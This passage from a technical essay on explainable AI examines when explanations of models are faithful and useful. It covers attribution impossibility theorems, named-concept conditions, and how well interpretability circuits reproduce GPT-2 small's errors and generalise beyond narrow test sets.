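with a weight of 1 on income and 0 on debt. It matches the model exactly on all of these inputs. If the applicant wants to know whether a raise of $2,000 would be enough, the approximation gives the right answer, which is yes. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off half the debt would help, the approximation implies that it would not. In fact the debts would no longer exceed $30,000, the model would subtract nothing, and the score would rise to 38.

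Fleisher discusses a similar loan case and defends the zero because people are more likely to make small changes. This is reasonable for most applicants, but the zero would be unhelpful to an applicant who is about to inherit money, and it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises debt. A faithfulness score calculated on nearby inputs would not reveal the problem, because the approximation is perfect there.

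The applicant is also likely to misread the zero. Fleisher says that this kind of flag works because any competent user will recognise the value as flagrantly false. Physicists know that molecules interact, so they take the assumption that they don't as advice to ignore the interactions for now. An applicant who sees no bar for debt on a chart lacks this kind of background knowledge and will naturally conclude that the model doesn't use debt. Sullivan attributes much of the ideal gas law's success to an audience that knows where the idealisations are, but many users of AI explanations know little about machine learning. Here it would be enough to add that debt makes no difference as long as it stays above $30,000.

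Somebody also has to decide which errors are harmless, and that person may not be the one who suffers from them. Sullivan describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the simplification.

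Lenders face a similar choice when they explain why they refused a loan. An explanation that lists only what the applicant could change will leave out race and gender, even if one of them affected the decision most. Sullivan accepts such an explanation as advice on how to get a loan, as long as the applicant understands that it does not explain the refusal.

### Faithful enough for a purpose

Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness by task and by region of inputs fits these cases well. Such grades would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. For example, a method might be faithful enough to explain a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, but not one that answers questions. They leave the exact definition of these degrees to future research.

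Grading faithfulness answers part of Rudin's objection, but only if the user also knows where the errors are. Suppose an explanation agrees with a lender's model on 900 of 1,000 applications, for a grade of 90%. If the 100 disagreements are scattered unpredictably, it has a one in ten chance of being wrong about any given application, and Rudin's objection still applies. If all 100 involve self-employed applicants, the lender can use the explanation for everyone else. A grade for matching outputs also shows little about which features the model used, which was the problem with the imitation of COMPAS.

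An explanation can therefore give understanding without being faithful in every respect, but it must be faithful enough on the matters people use it for, and they must know its limits. An imitation of COMPAS that relies on race might meet these requirements for someone who only wants to predict scores, but it could fail completely for someone investigating whether COMPAS uses race.

The limits of an explanation are usually harder to find for AI models than for gases. Physicists can use a more accurate equation to work out where the ideal gas law fails. Researchers rarely have an equivalent for a large neural network, but they can run the network on as many new inputs as they like. Wang and colleagues found a limit of their three-step account of GPT-2 small this way. They repeated both names, and the model still usually preferred the right one.

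## Why a faithful explanation may not be enough

A complete list of any neural network's weights, with the order in which the network uses them, is a perfectly faithful explanation because it leaves out nothing the model relied on. But GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights. A person who read one per second would need over three years to finish the list, and would still not know why the model continued a sentence with "Mary".

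*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point about single predictions: a list of every function the network applied to an input would explain the output completely but be useless to a human. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this list the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) compares the list with the qualities a good explanation should have. The list describes causes inside the model and is falsifiable, but it doesn't compress the weights at all or mention any of the concepts the network learned.

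### Giving the weights to a stronger reader

People learn nothing from the list of weights partly because they calculate slowly. In November 2026, several groups gave the weights of small networks to AI models instead.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict which simulated patients with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. They planted a relationship in most of the datasets, such as a risk that began to climb once an invented laboratory value passed 6. They then gave every weight to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, but did not let it run code. Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one run out of three. In the failed runs, Astra wrote that it could not do all the calculations it had planned. It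 correctly worked out how the network behaved around one central patient, then extended the result to all the other patients.

With a calculator, Astra found the relationship in 39 of 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the calculator hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. The weights contained the answer, but having them made no measurable difference once Astra had a calculator.

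Astra also reported true things about the networks that were of little interest to a doctor. Given a calculator and a network with no planted relationship, it listed between three and eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were real, and Astra got their sizes right, but they were small accidents of training. They matter for predicting the network's output but not for learning about the disease, and the faithful report does not separate them from its other findings.

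In one case, the weights alone did lead to a good explanation. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra write a network for the computer game Breakout directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Without running the network, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated it into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Anyone who reads the programs can see that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks.

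Trained networks were much harder to explain. On three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. The Breakout network was easy to explain because Astra had designed it as a program.

### Two models with the same attribution

Most users get a short summary, such as an attribution, which can be correct but omit what they need to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this happens with a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

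Methods in this family compare the model's output with its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline, and they have two properties. The first is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the whole difference:

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Each feature must then get the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model.

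Suppose a model has one feature, x, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the baseline is these four values. Here are two possible models:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution. At x = 1 it is 1 − 1 = 0 for both models. But moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises f by 1 and lowers g by 1. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the output will rise or fall, and may well conclude that x doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers on cancer trials who took SHAP values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result.

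The attribution of 0 is correct, because the output at x = 1 equals the average output. But the user wanted to know what would happen if x changed.

The attribution can also change while the behaviour near x = 1 stays the same. If f(3) were 5 instead of 1, the average would be 2 and the attribution at x = 1 would be −1. If f(3) were −3, the average would be 0 and the attribution would be 1. In both cases the output still rises by 1 between x = 1 and x = 2. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this in their proof by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution, adjusting only what the model does further away.

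It follows that no rule for reading the attribution can be reliable. Suppose a rule answers "rising" with probability r when the attribution is 0. It is right about f with probability r and right about g with probability 1 − r, so it can only do better on one by doing worse on the other. The theorem states this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's worst-case accuracy on models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case accuracy on models with the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

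### How far the result reaches

The theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range that the question is about, as x = 3 does here. The model must also come from a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple behaviour elsewhere, made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not. If the user knew that the model in the example was a straight line, the attribution at x = 1 would always be −0.5 times the slope, and the user could work out the slope exactly. (The sign would still be confusing. An attribution of −0.5 would mean that the output rises by 1 with each step.)

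The theorem is also about the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on f and g. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at that point), sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people rarely read a heat map one pixel at a time.

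The theorem is more significant than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. The paper calls it unsurprising because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. But f and g are each made of just two straight pieces, and the user asks only about the next step. The gradient is also a linear summary, and it answers that question correctly if the change is small enough. SHAP and integrated gradients fail because their numbers also depend on what the model does far from the input.

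A different weakness of the gradient is that the user doesn't know how small a change to the input must be for the gradient to describe its effect accurately. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. A user starts with background knowledge that limits the possible models, then learns the model's output for one input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the user would otherwise have considered possible.

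By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is smooth, because a smooth function's slope can change arbitrarily fast. It becomes informative if the user also knows limits on the slope and on how fast it changes. The same holds for decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no tests. SHAP is uninformative about trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing facts about the model's stability along with the explanation. The results are proofs about tabular data and concern what a user can conclude with certainty, so an explanation that fails the test may still help a user make a good guess.

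### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model in the example can compare f(1) with f(2) to find out whether the output rises. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of deciding exactly what to ask and then querying the model until the question is answered.

They also calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose that a model's output never changes faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If it can, by their formula a query that tests a randomly chosen change has at least a 40% chance of revealing it. The chance that five queries all miss is at most 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If ten features can change together, the chance per query drops to about 1 in 10,000, and the user needs roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method suits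 questions about only a few features.

Direct queries also require access to the model. A bank's auditors can run its credit model as often as they like, while a rejected applicant usually has only the explanation in the letter. And a query shows only what the model would output, whereas many explanations are also meant to show what parts of the network represent.

### A correct number with the wrong label

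Explanations of a model's internal parts usually pair a number with a label. For example, an explanation might be that a feature labeled "Texas" contributed a certain amount to the answer "Austin". The number and the label can each be wrong, and they need different tests.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) separate the two in a list of five conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, which builds language models whose outputs pass through a layer of named variables, called concepts. In its model Steerling-8B, the raw score for each possible token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept accounts for. The examples of failure in this table all concern an imaginary variable labelled "sports".

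| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable is part of the computation that produces the output | A researcher can detect sports in the model's activity, but the model never uses this information |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance | The attribution implies that removing the variable will lower the score by 2, and the score falls by 0.5 |
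| Validity | The model's training covered interventions of this kind | A researcher sets the variable to 50, when it never exceeded 3 in training |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the variable encodes | The variable also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | The named variables account for 5% of the score |

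Madsen and colleagues call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the other two semantic faithfulness. Concept leakage occurs when a variable encodes more than its label describes, as in the gender example.

Suppose a model scores job applications, and its "sports" variable is 1.0 if the applicant mentions a sport, plus 0.4 if the applicant is a man. The model multiplies the variable by 2 and adds the result to the score. If a man and a woman both mention tennis, "sports" gives the man 2.8 points and the woman 2.0. Both numbers are correct, and setting the variable to zero would lower each score by exactly that amount, so an ablation test would find nothing wrong.

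But an auditor would not find gender in the list of variables. If asked how the score would change had a woman submitted the man's application, the auditor would predict no change, but the score would fall by 0.8. The explanation correctly describes how the variable affects the output but misidentifies what the variable means.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reports a real example of correct calculations with wrong labels. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of networks that classify images, without naming the images or the classes. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, but Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude correctly worked out which outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also described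 a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a network trained on photographs of animals, and it gave the name "frog" to an output whose main feature responded most strongly to trees. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, but they show how easily a model can calculate correctly and still give the results familiar but wrong labels.

Coverage matters because an explanation can satisfy the other four conditions and still account for very little. If a token's score is 3.0 and the concepts contribute only 0.1, the sum is exact, but the other 2.9 is in the remainder. Madsen and colleagues added penalties during training to keep the remainder small.

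Guide Labs has a stake in this list because its own architecture meets some of the conditions by design. Steerling-8B adds up the contributions of its concepts, which guarantees nativeness and exact agreement when somebody edits a concept. The full definition also applies only to models whose training or fine-tuning produces these properties, so it excludes explanations of an ordinary model made after training. The individual conditions are still useful, because for any feature a sparse autoencoder finds, researchers can check whether the model uses it, whether its label is right and how much of the output it accounts for.

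Even a model that met all five conditions would be only partly explained. The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the network that reads the text and sets the concepts' values remains opaque. A user could learn exactly how much "sports" contributed to an output without learning why the model treated the text as being about sports.

### Other lists of requirements

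In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want explanations to meet the standards of a scientific theory. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning a test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes. It should also be predictive, meaning it specifies what the model will do under new conditions.

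Their main example is a model that translates from English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a neuron whose activity makes the translation masculine. A researcher could label the neuron "doctor" or "male", and both labels would fit the data equally well. The choice matters because the model is biased if it infers gender from the profession, but not if it is expressing a gender stated in the text. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor would help to decide, since the neuron should be active only if "doctor" is the right label.

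Lee and colleagues conclude that falsifiability and reproducibility are necessary but not sufficient, and that adding prediction makes them sufficient. They are not quite consistent about reproducibility. They first require a reproducible label to hold outside the training data, which would rule out one of the two labels, but later say that both labels are reproducible. The example works best if reproducibility only means finding the same neuron, with the same effect, each time.

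Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none gets a clear yes on all three standards. Models with a layer of named concepts, the kind that Guide Labs builds, get a yes for falsifiability, a maybe for reproducibility and a no for prediction. Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition also tests prediction, but of what happens when somebody edits a variable, while Lee and colleagues want to predict how a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, so the two papers don't contradict each other here. The ratings are judgements from a position paper and aren't backed by new experiments.

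Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that what an explanation needs besides faithfulness depends on its use. Their examples are completeness, robustness, fairness and computational efficiency. A regulator's auditor may care most about robustness, while a developer debugging a model interactively needs answers quickly. They call an explanation complete when it covers enough of the model's behaviour for the task, whereas completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is an arithmetic property.

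They give two examples of faithful explanations that fail their users. A person refused a loan might correctly learn that the model would have approved somebody younger, but the applicant can't change their age. A saliency map of a mammogram might correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without indicating any risk factors or helping the radiologist decide what to do next. The same map could satisfy a developer who is checking whether the model relies on lesions or on marks on the film.

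Researchers seem to test faithfulness far more often than usefulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and 11% as including a study with users. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the 25 they checked by hand.

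The clearest recurring requirement is that a test could contradict the explanation. Madsen and colleagues call this agreement, Lee and colleagues cover it under falsifiability and prediction, and Moshkovitz and colleagues include "falsifiable claims" in a checklist they propose for research papers. Coverage and completeness both concern how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for, and Lee and colleagues have no equivalent. Reproducibility and robustness both concern stability, which the Guide Labs conditions omit. Only Madsen and colleagues explicitly require accurate labels, though the translation example also depends on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues are the only ones who make the list of requirements depend on the user's purpose.

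These proposals can be tested on the complete list of a model's weights, which a good set of requirements should rule out. Taken literally, all three of Lee and colleagues' standards are met by the list, because any error in it would show up in the output, it is the same every time, and anyone with a computer can use it to predict what the model will do on a new input. The list also does well on most of the Guide Labs conditions, failing mainly on interpretation because individual weights come without descriptions. Labeling every weight would not help a reader much, so a set of requirements also needs to limit how long or complicated an explanation can be.

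## Whether the test inputs represent what the model will meet

The lists of requirements all ask for a test that could contradict the explanation, but a test can do so only on the inputs it includes. A faithfulness score is usually an average over an evaluation set, the inputs on which researchers test the explanation. Suppose that the set contains several kinds of input. If w is the share of each kind and s is its average score, then

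overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

A kind of input that makes up little of the test set hardly affects the total score, and a kind that is missing doesn't affect it at all. The score therefore supports claims only about similar inputs in similar proportions. Representativeness is how well the test set covers the inputs and behaviours the explanation is about.

Evaluation sets for circuits are often narrow. In the IOI sentences of *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), people give each other one of only eight things, such as a ring or a basketball. With 15 templates and two name orders, that makes 240 combinations, apart from changes of name and place. Wu and Barez point out that researchers have mostly used the normalised circuit score on small, purpose-built tasks like this one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists carefully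 selected examples and narrow samples among the field's current problems.

A narrow set of test inputs is fine if the claim is narrow too. But describing a circuit as "for indirect object identification" suggests that it explains how the model identifies indirect objects in general, including when the model fails.

### Agreement on the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI sentences and found 884 on which GPT-2 small wrongly scored the repeated name above the indirect object. They ran four circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the sentences that the model got right. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads. The other three came from automatic searches for circuits that matched the model's output, with no extra reward for correct answers.

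They measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. Correct agreement is this rate on sentences the model gets right, and error agreement is the rate on sentences it gets wrong. The results below are percentages for mean ablation; other ablations gave different figures.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct agreement, matched | Error agreement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
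| 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 | 11.1 |

The 26-head circuit chose the correct name in about 85% of the sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit failed to reproduce the model's error, it gave the correct name. Its higher accuracy on the task makes it a worse explanation of the model, yet its normalised faithfulness score was 0.956.

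The average hides the problem because errors are rare. In a separate set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors. The 26-head circuit agreed with it on 99.34% of the other 25,775 sentences and on 14.22% of the errors, so its overall agreement was

(25,775 × 0.9934 + 225 × 0.1422) / 26,000 ≈ 98.6%

A program that always gave the right name would score 25,775 / 26,000, or 99.1%, while reproducing none of the errors. The circuit's overall agreement also depends on how common errors are. If the model had erred on a fifth of these sentences, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, and the two agreement rates had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been 82%.

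The gap could arise simply because most of the model's errors are near ties, which any small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer for which the model's scores for the two names differed by about the same amount. They found a match for 805 of the 884 errors, and the last two columns of the table give the results. Near ties explain part of the gap, especially for EAP-IG, but a gap of almost 40 points remains even for its circuit.

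They then searched 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence for what the 26-head circuit was missing, and restored 63 of them. On the 26,000 sentences, which they had kept out of the search, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement to 41.3% at most. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name until it had lost as many correct answers raised it to only 20.4%. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%.

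Many of the recovered errors depended on the object. When the researchers replaced the added heads' information about the object with the corresponding information for "snack", the circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 sentences. The three-step procedure for IOI doesn't include the object, even though the object helps determine when GPT-2 small fails.

Circuits don't always reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers. In one test on Python documentation, where the model was wrong about a third of the time, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. On multiple-choice science questions, circuits did reproduce errors less often, but in some settings the gap disappeared when errors were compared with correct answers where the model was similarly close to a tie.

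Including more errors when searching for a circuit makes the circuit match the model more often on errors but less often on correct answers. When errors made up half of the sentences that ACDC used to find an IOI circuit, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 44.2%, and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.4%. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

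### Average and worst cases

Two years earlier, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had also found that objects matter, by searching for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. They paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activity for ablated parts. Over these million pairs, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64.

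Many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They also doubt that the circuit would work for objects missing from the list, such as an atomic bomb.

Their test was harsher than the original because the replacement activity could come from a sentence with a different object and place, as well as different names. A circuit can still do well on a harsh test. The Greater-Than circuit, which completes a span of years, had a largest divergence of 5.31, close to the IOI circuit's average, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

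Some very bad scores on single inputs come only from dividing by a small number, which also distorted Wu and Barez's scores. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that extreme normalised scores usually came from prompts on which the model's output barely changed, and that the circuits were not unusually far from the model on these prompts.

The KL divergence has no such denominator, so this objection doesn't apply to the results for romantic objects. The objection does mean that anyone who reports the worst normalised scores should also report the size of the gap before dividing.

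### Inputs from another source

A search for the worst case covers only the inputs that researchers have collected. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading a single collection can be. They read the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, to find out what the neuron responded to.

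Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron that failed on the other two.

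Like neuron 221, other neurons showed different patterns in different collections. The researchers tested 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. They trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar, so the sentences that most activate a neuron in one collection can share a topic that has little to do with the neuron's role elsewhere. Random mixtures of neurons produced such patterns about as often as single neurons did.

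Simplified versions of a model can also seem accurate until the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the lists of numbers that an attention head compares to determine where it attends, keeping only the four directions in which the lists varied most. The simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

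In another simplification, the researchers forced the head to attend only to its highest-scoring position. This made little difference until brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, so anyone who used it to predict the original's behavior would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

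They found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% for Java, and to as little as 61% for programming languages the model had not seen in training. But they found no clear drop on Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change of input exposes a flaw.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers one reason for these failures. In a small network, the two directions with the most variation were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions. An evaluation set of easy cases would not have revealed what the simplification had lost.

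Changing the inputs can raise an input attribution method's faithfulness score even when the method does no better than chance on the new inputs. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained a model on Yelp reviews and then tested it on a different dataset of sentences expressing praise or criticism. They used a version of sufficiency in which higher is better. The score for integrated gradients rose from 0.25 on Yelp to 0.41 on the new sentences, but the score for words picked at random rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method had lost its small advantage over chance. They recommend trusting a method on new kinds of input only if it beats random attribution there.

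### One task and several mechanisms

Inputs that look like examples of one task may also differ in how the model processes them. To see what a standard search would do with such a mixture, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined two tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was recalling the contents of boxes: the prompt listed which item was in which box, and the model had to name the item in one of them. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta:

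| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's inputs, which suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for each. But the circuit found on the mixture of tasks does well on both. About 98% of its connections also belong to at least one of the separate circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms. A high score on both tasks doesn't show whether a circuit contains one mechanism or two.

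The same could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or whether the sentence was active or passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a test as a failure when the circuit scored worse than the circuit found for that variant by more than sampling noise could explain.

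Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, found on questions about the first item in the list, scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In all nine pairs from another task, completing a repeated sequence, each circuit worked on the other variant.

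*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences, found by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups depended on smaller changes of wording. Wu and colleagues used a different method and also found that circuits depended on the template. They doubt that researchers can ever find one complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

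How much circuits vary between prompts also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how much of each prompt's circuit was made up of parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts for the same task. The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. But the larger parts also recurred in unrelated tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit of large parts lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Finding the same parts across a task's prompts is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism specific to that task.

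Finding different parts in two circuits is also weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average about 39% of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 37% shared by two circuits from different bands.

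These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections found in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands at least 81% as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The tests might have been too weak to detect separate mechanisms, so the researchers trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The same tests detected the difference in six networks that the researchers had already confirmed used different parts for the two rules. The researchers did not look for differences at particular positions in the text or among features inside a part, so such differences remain possible.

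This doesn't contradict Rai and colleagues, who changed the structure of the prompts as well as the vocabulary and also relied mainly on testing circuits across inputs. But it suggests caution about the 86 pairs in which only one circuit worked on both variants. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, not to separate mechanisms.

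Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, but a harder variant might still need more of the same mechanism. The 7 pairs in which both circuits failed are better evidence of separate mechanisms. A score of 0.27 is still a failure for someone using the explanation, whatever the cause.

### Choosing better test inputs

A larger sample from the same source would not fix these problems. With 26,000 IOI sentences, the standard error of an agreement rate of 98.6% is about 0.07 percentage points. Four times as many sentences would halve that error, but the agreement rate would still be an average over the same templates and objects.

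Guarantees about bad cases also hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that a researcher who draws 1,049 random inputs can find, with 95% confidence, a divergence that at least 99% of inputs will not exceed. If those inputs come from the IOI generator, which uses only eight objects, the guarantee doesn't cover sentences about other objects, however many inputs the researcher draws.

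More data can make a circuit more stable without making it more general. Wu and colleagues distinguished between the variation caused by drawing a new batch of prompts and the variation caused by rephrasing them. They reduced the variation between batches with a better way to score connections, but circuits still depended on how the prompts were phrased.

A larger sample helps researchers study rare cases that the source already produces, provided they score those cases separately. Zhang and colleagues needed 100,000 sentences to collect 884 errors. They recommend reporting correct agreement and error agreement side by side, along with the number of prompts used for each. This takes little extra work but requires enough cases of each kind, so they left out two tasks on which the model had made only seven and five errors. Researchers also have to know which kinds of cases to separate, and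 few people would have thought to score romantic objects separately.

A worst-case search can find a group of inputs on which the circuit fails, even if no one guessed that group beforehand. It doesn't show how common the failure is, so it works best alongside separate scores. After the search finds failures on sentences about kisses and necklaces, researchers can collect more of these sentences and measure how often the circuit fails on them.

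To test an explanation beyond the original source of inputs, researchers need variants that they did not use to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and Friedman and colleagues recommend testing on inputs unlike the training data. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit from Seth and colleagues, includes a transfer ratio calculated from a circuit's faithfulness on a source dataset and on a target dataset. Of these methods, held-out variants give the most direct evidence for a general claim. They can't cover every phrasing, so a researcher who has tested 15 templates should either try others or limit the claim to those 15. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do on unseen inputs.

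Researchers can also try to group inputs by mechanism before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues scored how much each connection mattered for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores, and found a circuit for each group. The method separated different tasks perfectly, and it mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs where each variant's circuit had failed on the other. In 4 of those pairs, the new circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with 2 pairs when the prompts were grouped at random.

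For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting, even though the researchers had given it the number of groups to find. It is therefore best to treat the groups as hypotheses to test on new variants. Rai and colleagues also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a user would have to do before knowing which circuit applies.

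## Whether other explanations fit equally well

Two explanations can pass the same tests equally well, even on a broad, well-chosen set of inputs. If they describe different mechanisms, the tests give no reason to believe one over the other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out among the candidates.

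### Two circuits that tie

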